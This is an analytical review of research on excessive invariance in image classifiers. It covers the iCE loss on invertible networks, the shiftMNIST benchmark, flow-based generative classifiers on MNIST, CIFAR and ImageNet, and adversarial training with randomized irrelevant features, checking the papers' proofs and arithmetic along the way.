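The proof is short. Mutual information is never negative, so complete removal and the ban on new information together give I_A(y; z_n) = 0. The chain rule under A then becomes I_A(y; x) = I_A(y; z_s | z_n). By the no-synergy assumption, the right side is at most I_A(y; z_s). And since the scores are computed from the image, they cannot contain more label information than the image does, so I_A(y; z_s) ≤ I_A(y; x). The two inequalities together give

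I_A(y; z_s) = I_A(y; x).

This equality has the information in the altered images on the right, whereas the printed statement has the information in the training images. These can differ if, for example, the adversary replaces every image with a blank one. All the quantities under A are then zero, so the last two assumptions hold whatever the network learned, and so does the equality that the proof supports. But I_D(y; x) is still 3.32 bits, so the printed equality would require blank images to reveal the digit. The slip matters little in the intended case, where people can still label every altered image and the classes stay balanced, because both quantities are then 3.32 bits.

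The no-synergy assumption is needed because two parts of an image can each carry no information about the label and still identify it together, like the numbers a and b above. If a were the score and b the nuisance variable, I(y; z_s) and I(y; z_n) would both be zero.

The ban on new information is harder to justify. *Adversarial Examples* (2019), a set of reading notes on the paper, points out that the ban and complete removal together force I_A(y; z_n) to be exactly zero, and calls this a strong constraint. The ban limits what the adversary may do, but nothing in the loss enforces it, and an adversary who edits pixels can change whatever the nuisance variables respond to.

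A two-number image shows how easily this assumption fails. Let the class y be +1 or −1. The first number is a planted marker p that always equals y in the training data. The second is a "shape" s = y + u, where u is a small random variation in style that has nothing to do with the class. One additive coupling block can copy p and subtract it from s:

z_s = p
z_n = s − p

On training data z_n = u, so the nuisance variable contains no label information. The score identifies the class perfectly, even though the network ignores the shape. If u is normally distributed, the likelihood term also has nothing to penalize, because z_n is independent of the score and the block preserves volume.

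Suppose the adversary removes the marker by setting p to 0. An image with y = +1 and u = 0.2, which used to give z_s = 1 and z_n = 0.2, now gives z_s = 0 and z_n = 1.2. The score is 0 for every image, and only the nuisance variable carries information about the class. I_A(y; z_n) has risen from 0 to 1 bit, which the theorem assumes cannot happen.

Both checks on the trained network would miss this error. A new classifier trained on z_n cannot predict the class, because z_n contains only style on the training distribution. Metameric sampling with the score of image A and the nuisance variable of image B gives p = y_A and s = y_A + u_B, which is A's class in B's style, as intended. The method only uses nuisance values from real images, and the inverse always restores the matching shape along with the marker. To expose the error, one has to change the shape without changing the marker, for example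 with p = 1 and s = −0.8. Then z_n is −1.8, a value that no training image produces, and the network still outputs +1.

The theorem concerns information, not accuracy. If an alteration gave every "3" the scores of a "5" and every "5" the scores of a "3", the scores would still contain all 3.32 bits, but the network would misclassify all of those digits.

### What changed on ordinary digits

Jacobsen and colleagues trained the same invertible architecture on MNIST with cross-entropy and with iCE, keeping all other settings equal. They then trained a separate classifier on each network's nuisance variables. The last row of the table gives the minimum amount of label information implied by that classifier's error, using Fano's inequality.

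| | Cross-entropy | iCE |
|---|---|---|
| Test error of the class scores | 0.39% | 0.38% |
| Test error of a new classifier on the nuisance variables | 0.34% | 27.70% |
| Label information left in the nuisance variables (of 3.32 bits) | at least 3.28 | at least 1.59 |

Clean accuracy was essentially unchanged, since the difference of 0.01 points is one image out of the 10,000 in the test set. The nuisance variables became much less useful for recognizing digits, and digit recognition from them had about 80 times as many errors as before.

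Training with iCE also changed the metamers. To make the published examples, Jacobsen and colleagues held one image's scores fixed and moved its nuisance variables in equal steps towards those of another image. With the network trained on cross-entropy, the image turned into a different digit while the scores stayed the same. With the iCE network, only the handwriting style changed. As with the earlier metamers, the evidence is a set of sample images, and no panel of labelers counted how often the digit stayed the same.

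An error of 27.70% is still far from the 90% that guessing would give. The new classifier recognized more than seven digits in ten from variables that should have contained no trace of them. Fano's inequality turns this into bits. For an error rate e and ten classes, the remaining uncertainty about the label satisfies

H(y | z_n) ≤ h(e) + e · log2 9,

where h(e) = −e log2 e − (1 − e) log2 (1 − e) is the uncertainty about whether the classifier is right, and log2 9 is the most that can remain about which of the other nine digits is correct when it is wrong. With e = 0.277:

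- h(0.277) = 0.513 + 0.338 = 0.851 bits
- 0.277 · log2 9 = 0.277 · 3.170 = 0.878 bits
- H(y | z_n) ≤ 0.851 + 0.878 = 1.73 bits
- I(y; z_n) ≥ 3.32 − 1.73 = 1.59 bits

So at least 1.59 bits, nearly half of the label information, remained in the nuisance variables, and the theorem's assumption of complete removal did not hold for the trained network. Jacobsen and colleagues take the new classifier's poor performance as a sign that little class information is left there, which is too generous. The classifier gives only a lower bound, and a stronger one might have found more.

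The proof still yields something when removal is incomplete. Without setting I_A(y; z_n) to zero, the same steps give

I_A(y; z_s) ≥ I_A(y; x) − I_A(y; z_n).

If an alteration leaves the nuisance variables as informative as they were on the test data, the guaranteed information about the digit in the scores is at most 3.32 − 1.59 = 1.73 bits. By Fano's inequality, a network whose scores leave 1.59 bits of uncertainty about the digit has an error rate of at least about 25%. So even if the other two assumptions hold, the weakened guarantee does not rule out a network that misclassifies a quarter or more of the altered digits.

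The metamers may keep their digit even though so much label information remains because handwriting style is itself a clue to the digit. An "8" usually has more ink than a "1", so a classifier given only the amount of ink can rule out some digits, but adding ink to a "1" does not make it an "8". Information of this kind in z_n would be harmless. The 27.70% figure does not distinguish it from information about strokes that do determine the digit.

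Jacobsen and colleagues also use the metamers to address the concern that the nuisance classifier may be too weak. If z_n contained the digit in a form too complicated for the classifier to read, running the network backwards should reveal it, because the inverse can decode anything the network has encoded. This is a good argument against z_n containing information scrambled like the product of a and b. It does not cover the two-number example, where z_n is uninformative on real images and the network still ignores the shape.

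### Digits with a planted clue

The two-number example is a miniature of shiftMNIST, a benchmark that Jacobsen and colleagues made for the same paper. They added a feature to the MNIST training images that identifies the digit perfectly, then removed it or scrambled it in the test images. There are two versions:

- In binary shiftMNIST, every training image has one extra pixel whose position encodes the digit. The test images lack this pixel.
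- In textured shiftMNIST, the digits sit on textured backgrounds taken from a collection of texture photographs. In training, each digit class has its own kind of texture. In the test images, the textures are paired with digits at random.

People would have no trouble with either change, since the digit stays visible. Networks trained with cross-entropy made no errors on the training set but misclassified most of the test images. Jacobsen and colleagues tested an ordinary ResNet and their invertible network, and trained only the invertible network with iCE, which needs access to the nuisance variables.

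| Network and loss | Test error, binary version | Test error, textured version |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.80% | about 88% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.09% | 73.71% |
| Invertible network, iCE | 34.73% | 59.99% |

The paper's headline result is an improvement of up to 38 points on the binary version and about 28 on the textured one. Both figures compare the invertible network trained with iCE against the ResNet trained with cross-entropy, so they reflect the change in architecture as well as the change in loss. The printed difference for the binary version, 38.33, does not match the printed errors, since 73.80 − 34.73 = 39.07, so one of the three numbers must be a misprint.

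The two invertible networks differ only in their loss, so comparing them shows the effect of iCE. On the binary version, iCE lowered the error from 57.09% to 34.73%, a drop of 22.36 points, or about two fifths. On the textured version, it lowered the error from 73.71% to 59.99%, a drop of 13.72 points, or just under a fifth. Changing from the ResNet to the invertible network, with cross-entropy for both, had already removed 16.71 points on the binary version and about 14 on the textured one. About half of the total gain on textured digits therefore came from changing the network.

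The remaining gains are substantial, given that training included no altered images. But the network misclassifies one digit in three because a single pixel is missing, so it has not learned to rely on shape. The same architecture trained with iCE on unmodified MNIST has an error rate of 0.38%.

The remaining errors have at least two possible explanations. The network may have kept part of the shape out of the scores, either because the nuisance classifier was too weak or because the network used the planted feature to cancel the shape out of z_n, as in the two-number example. Or the scores may contain the shape, but the highest score, which determines the prediction, still follows the missing pixel. Training a new classifier on the scores of the altered images would help to distinguish these explanations. If it recognized the digits, the scores would contain the shape, and the errors would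 come from predicting the class with the highest score. Jacobsen and colleagues report only the network's own predictions.

The failures on shiftMNIST are sensitivity errors by the definitions used for small edits, because removing the pixel changes the prediction but not the true label. The underlying cause is still excessive invariance, since a network that ignores shape also gives the same answer for a "3" and a "5" with the same marker. But the benchmark does not test such pairs, so its error rates are indirect evidence about invariance errors.

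*Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) describes a later benchmark of similar design, Colored MNIST, in which the task is to separate digits from 0 to 4 from digits from 5 to 9. In the version with a single training set, 80% of the low digits are red and 20% green, with the proportions reversed for the high digits. The test set swaps the colours, so a network that relies on colour does worse than guessing. Colour predicts the training class better than shape does, but a network that used only colour would still have a cross-entropy of at least 0.72 bits, so ordinary training can reduce the loss further by using other features. In shiftMNIST, the marker alone is enough to bring the loss to zero, which makes it a harder test of whether a training objective can get a network to use shape.

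### Sensitivity attacks, photographs and later work

Jacobsen and colleagues did not measure how the iCE networks respond to ordinary adversarial examples. They argued in 2019 that robustness to small perturbations can increase invariance errors, so a loss that targets invariance errors could make networks more vulnerable to small perturbations. It is hard to guess whether iCE does. Scores that draw on several features may be harder to change by altering any single feature, or they may give an attacker more features to alter. The metameric images do not settle this, because they hold the scores fixed, while a sensitivity attack is meant to change them.

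They also did not measure invariance errors the way Tramèr and colleagues later did, with small edits that people had relabelled. The iCE networks therefore have no human agreement figure to compare with those of the defences in the 2020 study. Running this test would need no new method, since the edited digits exist and the networks are small.

The iCE results are also limited to MNIST, as *Adversarial Examples* noted in 2019. The iCE paper shows excessive invariance on ImageNet but does not try to remove it there. Estimation would be much harder on photographs. A 224 by 224 pixel ImageNet image with three colour channels has 150,528 values, which leaves 149,528 nuisance variables after the 1,000 class scores. A tight bound requires a nuisance classifier that can recognize whatever class information these variables contain. That might take something close to a full ImageNet classifier, retrained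 continually as the main network changes. With a weaker classifier, the loss could reach its minimum while most of the 9.97 bits of label information remained in the nuisance variables.

Another obstacle is that iCE is restricted to invertible networks, because a standard network has no nuisance variables for it to act on. According to the reading notes, invertible networks were rare outside generative modelling, and it is doubtful that the analysis carries over to standard convolutional networks.

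Narrow searches for the loss by name and for shiftMNIST found no later experiments with either, though a wider search might. *Exact Information Bottleneck with Invertible Neural Networks* addresses the related problem of estimating mutual information. It trains invertible networks on the information bottleneck objective, which rewards a representation for information about the label and penalizes it for information about the input in general. The method computes this objective without approximating mutual information, so it avoids the loose lower bound that weakens iCE. Researchers can also adjust the balance between modeling the images and separating the classes. The paper reports accuracy close to that of ordinary classifiers and reliable detection of inputs unlike the training data, but neither result measures invariance errors.

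## Invertible networks trained as generative classifiers

Independence cross-entropy keeps the usual classifier and removes label information from its unused outputs. A generative classifier instead learns a probability density p(x | y) over the images in each class y, and predicts the class under which a new image is most probable. Editing a "3" into a "5" should make the image less typical of threes and more typical of fives, so the prediction should change too.

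### From densities to predictions

An invertible network f makes it possible to compute this density exactly. The designer first chooses a simple distribution for the outputs z = f(x) of each class, usually a normal distribution centred on a learned class mean μ_y. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of the image:

log p(x | y) = log p(z | y) + log |det J(x)|.

The first term measures how typical the output is of class y. The second is the same volume correction as in the iCE loss. Bayes' rule turns the densities into class probabilities, where p(y) is the share of class y in the data:

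p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / Σ_k p(x | k) p(k).

The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability. If all classes are equally common, this is the class with the highest density.

Because the network cannot discard anything, every dimension of the input affects the density, but some output dimensions can have no effect on the choice between classes. The volume term is the same for all classes and cancels. If each class has a normal distribution with variance 1 in every direction, log p(z | y) is −½‖z − μ_y‖² plus a constant, so the classifier picks the class with the nearest mean. Suppose two classes have means (2, 0) and (−2, 0), and an image has the output (1, 5). The squared distances are 1 + 25 = 26 and 9 + 25 = 34. The second output makes the image improbable under both classes, but it adds the same 25 to each squared distance, so it does not affect the prediction.

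With C classes, the differences between the class means span at most C − 1 directions. For MNIST, this is at most nine of 784, so this kind of generative classifier also has nuisance variables. If the fitted densities are exactly right, those variables have the same distribution in every class and contain no label information, which is the condition the iCE penalty is meant to encourage.

Even then, the guarantee covers only images like those in the training data. In the earlier two-number example, a planted marker always equals the class (+1 or −1), and a "shape" equals the class plus some variation in style. Suppose the marker now varies slightly too, with a standard deviation of 0.1 within each class, and the shape has a standard deviation of 0.5. An edited image with marker 1 and shape −0.8 is 3.6 standard deviations from the typical shape of class +1, but its marker is 20 standard deviations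 from the typical marker of class −1. The generative classifier still outputs +1, which is an invariance error, because the marker was the more reliable feature in training. Unlike an ordinary classifier, it also computes a low density for the image under both classes. A threshold on that density could catch the edit.

### Why the label hardly counts in the likelihood

In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) tested whether such classifiers work in practice. They trained versions of Glow on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with one normal distribution per class. The variances also differed between classes, so in principle every output could influence the predicted class.

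Generative training maximizes the likelihood of images together with their labels. The loss splits into two parts:

−log p(x, y) = −log p(x) − log p(y | x).

For a network that ignores the label, the second part of the loss is 3.32 bits. The first part is about 10,660 bits per image, since the CIFAR-10 network needed 3.47 bits for each of an image's 3,072 colour values. Ignoring the label therefore adds about 0.03% to the loss, and a slightly better model of grass or sky can reduce the loss by more than using the label would.

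The accuracies fit this account. Plain likelihood training gave 96.9% on MNIST but only 56.8% on CIFAR-10. Dividing the density term by the number of input values, which gives the class term about 3,000 times its natural weight, raised CIFAR-10 accuracy to 83.2% and the code length from 3.47 to 3.54 bits per value. A third version, which reserves a few outputs for the class, as Jacobsen and colleagues had done, reached 84.0% at 3.53 bits. The problem also occurs outside invertible networks. PixelCNN++, a generative model that predicts an image pixel by pixel, had 25.48% accuracy with plain likelihood training and 85.78% with a heavily weighted class term.

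The same imbalance makes it hard to detect a wrong label from the density. With ten classes, the network is 99.999% confident in the right class if the image's log-likelihood is about 20 bits higher under that class than under any other. (The paper gives 6, which is the same difference in base-10 logarithms.) Log-likelihoods differ between test images by much more than this, so an image paired with its most likely wrong label does not stand out as an outlier, even when the network classifies it correctly and confidently.

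### Blending images from two classes

Fetaya and colleagues took pairs of correctly classified images from different classes and blended them pixel by pixel, in small steps from one to the other. A good density model should assign low density to the blends in the middle, which look like neither class. They set a density threshold below which an input counted as "not an image".

On MNIST, the density fell in the middle, as it should. All the blends stayed above the threshold in only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs. On CIFAR-10, the blends were on average slightly more probable than the real images they were made from. Every blend passed the threshold in all 1,179 pairs, although the same threshold rejected about a fifth of real test images. The class probabilities changed smoothly from one class to the other, without the sharp drop in confidence that occurred on MNIST.

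To find the cause, the researchers placed MNIST digits on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. Recognizing the digit stayed easy, with 98% accuracy, but the code length rose from 1.10 to 4.58 bits per value, more than for CIFAR-10. The blends now behaved as they had on CIFAR-10. The class determines much of how the pixels look in plain MNIST, but most of the variation in photographs is unrelated to the class, and the density mostly reflects that variation.

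An attack that exploited these blends had matching results. It starts from a real image of another class and moves towards the original while the classifier's prediction stays wrong and the density stays above the threshold. The attack never succeeded within an l2 distance of 1.5 on MNIST, but it always succeeded within a distance of 33/255 on CIFAR-10.

These tests measure sensitivity errors and outlier detection. Fetaya and colleagues did not measure invariance errors, and people could not assign a class to most halfway blends. The results bear on invariance only indirectly. On CIFAR-10, a density threshold is unlikely to flag an edit that turns one class into another, because images all along paths between classes have ordinary densities.

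A better density model would not necessarily help. The researchers constructed a case in which the model's distribution is as close to the true one as desired, yet a small change can still push almost half of all inputs into a confident error. One class lies mostly in a thin shell around a ball and only rarely inside the ball. The model spreads this class evenly over both. In high dimensions nearly all the volume is in the shell, so the model gives the class almost no probability inside the ball and assigns the ball to the other class. Moving a point slightly inwards from the shell into the ball then changes the prediction but not the true label, and the model's density for the point rises.

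### A weight between density and accuracy

Ardizzone, Rother and colleagues (2020), in *Training Normalizing Flows with the Information Bottleneck for Competitive Generative Classification*, built a loss in which the balance is adjustable. (The information-bottleneck paper at the end of the previous section is an earlier version of this work.) The information bottleneck minimizes I(x; z) − β I(y; z). For an invertible network the first term is infinite, since z determines x exactly. Adding a tiny amount of random noise to each image makes it finite. Up to constants, and in the limit of small noise, the loss becomes

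−log p(x) − β log p(y | x).

At β = 1 this is the ordinary likelihood loss. Ardizzone and colleagues explain that training then pulls an output towards the mean of its own class but does not push it away from the other means, so the class means tend to collapse together. A larger β also pushes the output away from the other means.

Since −log p(x) grows with the number of input values d, they report the weight as γ = β/d. On CIFAR-10, γ = 1 means β = 3,072. At this setting the loss is almost identical to the reweighted loss of Fetaya and colleagues, which multiplies the class term by 1 + 1/d instead of 1. The error was 10.27%, compared with 16.8% in the earlier study, so the improvement must come from the architecture and the training procedure, including more training and smoothed labels.

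| Training | Error, CIFAR-10 | Bits per value, CIFAR-10 | Error, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invertible, ordinary likelihood | 61.75% | 4.81 | 97.92% |
| Invertible, ordinary likelihood, class means fixed apart | 40.04% | 4.83 | 69.28% |
| Invertible, balanced (γ = 1 for CIFAR-10, 0.1 for CIFAR-100) | 10.27% | 5.25 | 42.57% |
| Invertible, class term only | 8.72% | 17.27 | 33.78% |
| Invertible, standard softmax classifier | 9.22% | not applicable | 37.54% |
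| ResNet | 6.51% | not applicable | 29.27% |

Ardizzone and colleagues report that the balanced setting on CIFAR-10 is about 10% worse on each measure than the best value at either extreme. This is right for the code length, which was 4.80 bits without the class term, but the error is 18% higher than with the class term alone. The balanced network makes 3.76 more errors per hundred images than the ResNet, but the invertible network trained as a standard classifier already makes 2.71 more, so modelling the density adds only about one percentage point. On CIFAR-100 it adds five points, even though the researchers chose a lower γ there.

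Ardizzone and colleagues did not test invariance errors or resistance to adversarial examples, but one of their observations concerns excessive invariance. When they ran the network backwards to generate images of each class, the frog class produced only textures. They conclude that the network recognizes frogs by texture alone. In that case, it would presumably still output "frog" if someone changed the animal's shape and kept its skin. The evidence is a few generated samples, and they also noticed that real images tend to lie away from the class means around which they drew those samples. Still, it suggests that a network can model the density of images and ignore shape when it classifies them.

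### ImageNet

Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020), in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*, applied the same loss to ImageNet. Their invertible network is modelled on ResNet-50 but has about three times as many parameters and needs about twice the computation. The table shows some of the β values they tried. Their β is on a different scale from the one above, and useful values lie roughly between 1 and 100. The corruption error summarizes mistakes on images with added noise, blur, weather effects or compression, and lower is better. The detection score measures how well the density separates these images from clean ones, where 50 is no better than guessing and 100 is perfect.

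| Network | Accuracy | Bits per value | Corruption error | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 67.30% | 4.34 | 98.5 | 67.9 |
| β = 2 | 71.73% | 6.14 | 92.5 | 73.6 |
| β = 8 | 74.59% | 12.35 | 86.8 | 65.9 |
| β = 32 | 76.18% | 22.68 | 83.1 | 55.8 |
| Class term only | 76.27% | 47.01 | 83.4 | 44.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 77.40% | not applicable | 78.2 | not applicable |

The invertible design lowers accuracy by about one point, and the density term lowers it by up to nine more. The networks with a low β can often detect corrupted images, but they do not classify them any better. The corruption error was higher than that of ResNet-50 at every value of β.

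The gain against sensitivity attacks was modest. Mackowiak and colleagues ran the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class, on 200 test images. The generative classifiers required changes roughly twice as large as ResNet-50, measured in l2 distance, but the attack succeeded on every image. At β = 1 and β = 2, the networks were also completely confident in the wrong class, even when the attack did not optimize for confidence.

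Mackowiak and colleagues did not measure invariance errors either, but two of their measurements suggest where such errors might come from. The class means differ mainly in 3,072 of the network's 150,528 outputs, which are the averages of each feature map over the image. The outputs that encode the finest spatial variation have almost no effect on the prediction. At β = 4 and below, each position in the last layer responded mostly to a region about 64 pixels wide, in images 224 pixels wide. They take this as a sign that local detail matters more for density than long-range structure. A network that relies on local detail could miss an edit that rearranges an object's overall shape, although nobody has tested this on these networks.

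### The direct test on ABS

The only direct measurement I found of invariance errors in a generative classifier is for ABS, an MNIST defence that appears in the agreement table in the first section. ABS uses variational autoencoders, generative networks that compress an image into a short code and reconstruct the image from it. They are not invertible, because the code leaves out some of the image, and they give only a lower bound on the density. Like the invertible classifiers, ABS predicts the digit whose model fits the image best.

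On the 55 digits whose human label changed after the l0 edits of Tramèr and colleagues, ABS agreed with people on 32 (58%) and the undefended network on 44 (80%). ABS also agreed with people less often than the undefended network on the l∞ edits. So modelling the images of each class did not stop ABS from giving the old label to many digits that people read as new ones.

It is less clear that the generative approach made things worse. On l0 edits, ABS had the highest agreement of the five defended networks, and in the 2019 version of the study it was slightly ahead of the undefended network. ABS also resists sensitivity attacks far better than the undefended network. As with adversarial training, that may explain the lower agreement, whichever method produced the resistance.

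The result also transfers poorly to invertible networks, which cannot leave detail out of the density as an autoencoder can. None of the three studies of invertible classifiers included this test, although Tramèr and colleagues published their edited digits and the human labels. Fetaya and colleagues' MNIST networks would be the natural candidates, because they reached 99% accuracy and their density fell between classes.

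### Diffusion models

More recent work has turned to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) attaches small classifiers to the internal features of a diffusion model and tests them on images with changes too small for people to notice. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) uses such features as an extra training signal alongside adversarial training, and reports that classifiers trained only on frozen diffusion features are less robust than adversarially trained ones. Both papers define robustness as stable predictions under such changes, so their results concern sensitivity errors. A narrow search for work from 2025 and 2026 on diffusion-based classifiers found no measurements of invariance errors. The search did not cover newer flow-based classifiers.

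## Randomizing irrelevant features during adversarial training

Generative training is meant to make a network account for the whole image. A simpler remedy is to keep ordinary adversarial training but vary the features that should not matter, so that the network cannot rely on them. Tramèr and colleagues proposed this in 2020, supported it with a small mathematical model, and tried it on MNIST.

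### A feature that survives too much noise

The model shows how a classifier can keep 99% accuracy under noise large enough to change the true label of every input. Each input starts with a coin toss c, either +1 or −1, and consists of d + 2 numbers:

- x1 equals c/2. The oracle's label is the sign of x1.
- x2 equals c with probability (1 + 1/k)/2, and −c otherwise.
- Each of the remaining d numbers follows a normal distribution with mean c/√d and variance k.

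The constant k describes how varied the inputs are. A value of 100 represents everything people could label, including untidy and unusual inputs. At that value, x2 matches c only 50.5% of the time, so it barely predicts the class. Data sets are usually tidier. MNIST digits, for example, are centred, straightened and nearly black and white. The model represents this by lowering k to 1 + α, where α is small. The true feature x1 stays the same, while the others become more predictive. With α = 0.02, x2 matches c with probability (1 + 1/1.02)/2, or 99.0%.

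Suppose an adversary may change every number by up to 0.99. A classifier that uses the sign of x2 keeps its 99% accuracy, because 1 − 0.99 is still positive. But the same adversary can move x1 from 0.5 to −0.49, which changes the oracle's label but not the classifier's output. This attack works on every input that was classified correctly, so the classifier's accuracy under attack is zero when measured against the oracle's labels.

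Adversarial training at this limit favours x2 over x1, even though the sign of x1 is the better predictor without noise. When the noise exceeds 1/2, the adversary can always reverse that sign while the training label stays the same, so a classifier based on x1 scores 0% on the training objective and one based on x2 scores 99%.

For MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues give the number of bright pixels in an "8" as a feature that corresponds to x2, because noise of 0.4 does not disturb it.

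The model also assumes that a small share δ of the training labels are wrong, which causes two problems in the proofs. The first is that the 99% figure ignores these mistakes, but this doesn't affect the argument, since x2 still matches the labels about 98% of the time if 1% of them are wrong. The second, more serious problem is in how Tramèr and colleagues use the many weak features to explain sensitivity errors. With d = 10,000, each weak feature has a mean of only ±0.01, but their sum predicts the class about 84% of the time, and moving each by 0.02 makes the sum point to the wrong class just as often. They argue that the most accurate classifier puts some weight on these features and is therefore easy to fool. But the labelling mistakes in the model are random, so the other features add nothing once x1 is known, and the most accurate classifier uses x1 alone. The argument works only if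 x1 is hard to learn, which they mention in a footnote as an alternative. The result about x2 does not depend on this.

### What randomizing removes

Suppose that each time the network trains on an input, a coin toss determines the sign of x2, and the weak features are redrawn around zero. The label stays the same because none of these features affects it. The table shows the two classifiers' worst-case accuracy against the oracle's label for the original input, ignoring labelling mistakes.

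| Classifier | No noise | Noise up to 0.4 | Noise up to 0.99 | Noise up to 0.99, other features randomized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign of x1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Sign of x2 | 99% | 99% | 99% | 50% |

With randomization, no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy when the perturbation limit is 0.99, because the adversary can move x1 to zero in both classes and the other features no longer carry any information about the label. When the limit is below 1/2, the adversary cannot do this, and the sign of x1 still gives perfect accuracy.

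Randomization leaves x1 as the only useful feature at sensible limits, and it makes training fail visibly at excessive limits, where training would otherwise have produced a classifier that looks robust. At an excessive limit such as 0.99, a network trained on the randomized data can at best guess.

This also bears on why overly robust networks can fit their training data at all, which the model was built to explain. They can do so only if no two training images from different classes lie within the noise limit of each other. Tramèr and colleagues think that even an infinitely large MNIST might contain none of their edited digits, because its digits are so tidy. Rotating and shifting the images fills some of these gaps in the data, since a rotated "5" may lie much closer to some "3" than any upright one does.

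### Rotated and shifted digits with added noise

For the MNIST experiment, Tramèr and colleagues trained networks against an adversary that slightly rotates and shifts a digit, then adds l∞ noise of up to ε, for values of ε between 0 and 0.4. They had made the label-changing edits in a similar way, also starting from rotated and shifted training images.

The MNIST experiment takes its range of rotations and shifts from *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017). That study found that adding randomly rotated and shifted images to the training data gives only modest protection against rotations and shifts chosen to fool the network, and that gradient methods do not reliably find the worst rotation. These findings probably explain the experiment's design. For each training image, the program samples ten random rotations and shifts, runs 40 steps of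 projected gradient descent on each, and trains on the result that fools the network most. That takes 400 gradient steps per image, compared with 40 in the experiment's ordinary adversarial training. Testing covers every rotation and shift in the range, with 100 gradient steps each.

The networks became harder to train as ε grew. At ε = 0.25 and above, training converged only after a warm start at ε = 0.2, with ε then raised by 0.05 every five epochs (passes through the training set). Accuracy against the combined adversary fell as ε rose. Without rotations and shifts, a network trained at 0.4 had kept 90% accuracy under noise of 0.4, which was implausibly high because a person could redraw many digits as different digits within the same limit. The falling accuracy is therefore what one would expect if augmentation were removing the unwanted solutions.

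The augmented networks also agreed with people more often on images whose label had changed after l∞ edits of up to 0.4. But those trained against large noise still agreed less often than an undefended network. Tramèr and colleagues plot these results without giving percentages, so the size of the gain is uncertain. If the curves are based on the 37 automatic edits that succeeded at this limit, each image changes the agreement rate by 2.7 percentage points. They did not report clean accuracy for these networks.

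Accuracy may also fall because rotations and noise are hard to resist together, even when neither changes the label. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves such a conflict for a similar toy model, in which one strongly predictive feature sits on a grid among many weak ones. Shifts of up to three pixels can move the strong feature to 49 positions. A classifier can ignore those positions and rely on the weak features, which small l∞ noise overwhelms, or rely on the strong feature, which a shift can hide among the others. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) likewise found that defences designed for l∞ noise fail when the adversary also rotates and shifts the image. In its simple statistical model, no linear classifier can resist the combination.

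If augmentation makes a network less resistant to noise, that alone may explain some of its extra agreement with humans, since agreement falls as resistance rises. Comparing augmented and ordinary networks with the same measured resistance would separate the two effects, but the published comparison matches them only by training limit.

One likely reason the augmented networks still do worse than an undefended one is that rotations and shifts randomize only some of the irrelevant features. Rotating or shifting a digit hardly changes its number of bright pixels, so a network can still use this count, the feature Tramèr and colleagues gave as their example. The generator of label-changing digits also sheared and resized its images, which the training adversary did not do. Varying size and stroke thickness during training might therefore help more, though the paper does not test this.

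The other reason is that this augmentation always preserves the label. A rotated "3" keeps the label "3" however the noise changes it, and the network never sees an edited "3" with the new label "5". At large noise limits, augmentation makes the wrong answer harder to learn, but the objective still rewards it. Training on edited digits with their new labels addresses this directly.

### Knowing which features are irrelevant

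In the toy model, randomizing x2 works because the designer knows that x2 does not matter. The designer could not reliably learn this from the training data alone, since both features predict the label almost perfectly. If the designer randomized x1 by mistake, the network would learn to ignore the only feature that determines the true label, and randomization would create the excessive invariance it was meant to remove. The same can happen with real images. Small rotations are harmless for digits, but a half turn makes a "6" into a "9".

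Newer methods still require the designer to specify the invariance. *Generative Hints* (Dimnaku, 2025) trains a generative model on the training images, uses it to produce new unlabelled ones, and penalizes the classifier whenever its predictions on these violate a known invariance, for example to shifts. Compared with standard augmentation, this raised accuracy by up to 2.10% on fine-grained image classification and by 1.29% on average on chest X-rays. These gains do not show whether the classifier still reacts to changes that matter.

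*Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (Asante, Tetteh and colleagues, 2026) also uses label-preserving augmentation, but to choose which images to perturb adversarially. The method measures how much a network's outputs change when an image is augmented, and perturbs only the 20–30% of images in each batch whose outputs change most. Robust accuracy matched or exceeded that of other methods on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two data sets with more classes, and training was faster. Robust accuracy counts sensitivity errors, so these results don't show whether the selection affects excessive invariance.

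Regularization can also weaken unwanted features without naming each one, but it has a similar risk. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) found in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* that these methods can suppress the features that determine the label along with the misleading ones.

### Noise along shortcut directions

A 2025 method tries to find irrelevant features automatically. It looks for shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not elsewhere, and adds noise to them during training. It adds the noise to the compressed code of a variational autoencoder, because a single number in the code may control a feature such as colour, which no single pixel does.

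For each number z_i in the code, the method calculates v_i, the strength of its correlation with the label, on a scale from 0 to 1. It then makes a noisy copy of the code,

z̃_i = z_i + η v_i e_i,

where e_i is standard normal noise and η sets the overall amount. A small classifier f on top of the code minimizes

L(f(z̃), y) + λ ‖f(z) − f(z̃)‖²,

together with the autoencoder's own loss. L is the cross-entropy, and the other term penalizes any difference between the outputs for the clean and the noisy code. For small amounts of noise, this penalty is roughly

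λ η² Σ_i v_i² ‖∂f/∂z_i‖².

The penalty for reacting to z_i is therefore proportional to v_i². In a test with coloured digits, the number controlling colour had a correlation of about 0.72, so the penalty on it is about 200 times as strong as on a number with a correlation of 0.05.

The coloured digits form a version of Colored MNIST, the task described earlier of telling low digits from high ones. A quarter of the labels are flipped at random, so a classifier that uses only shape can reach about 75% accuracy. The table compares the method with ordinary training. Worst-group accuracy is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any combination of label and shortcut.

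| Test | Ordinary training | Targeted noise |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, colour uninformative throughout | 74.4% | 68.8% |
| Coloured digits, colour matches every training label, then reversed | 0.0% | 70.3% |
| Blond hair in portraits, gender as shortcut, worst group | 27.5% | 58.9% |
| Land birds and water birds, background as shortcut, worst group | 23.9% | 31.0% |
| Tumour tissue from hospitals not seen in training | 81.6% | 83.3% |

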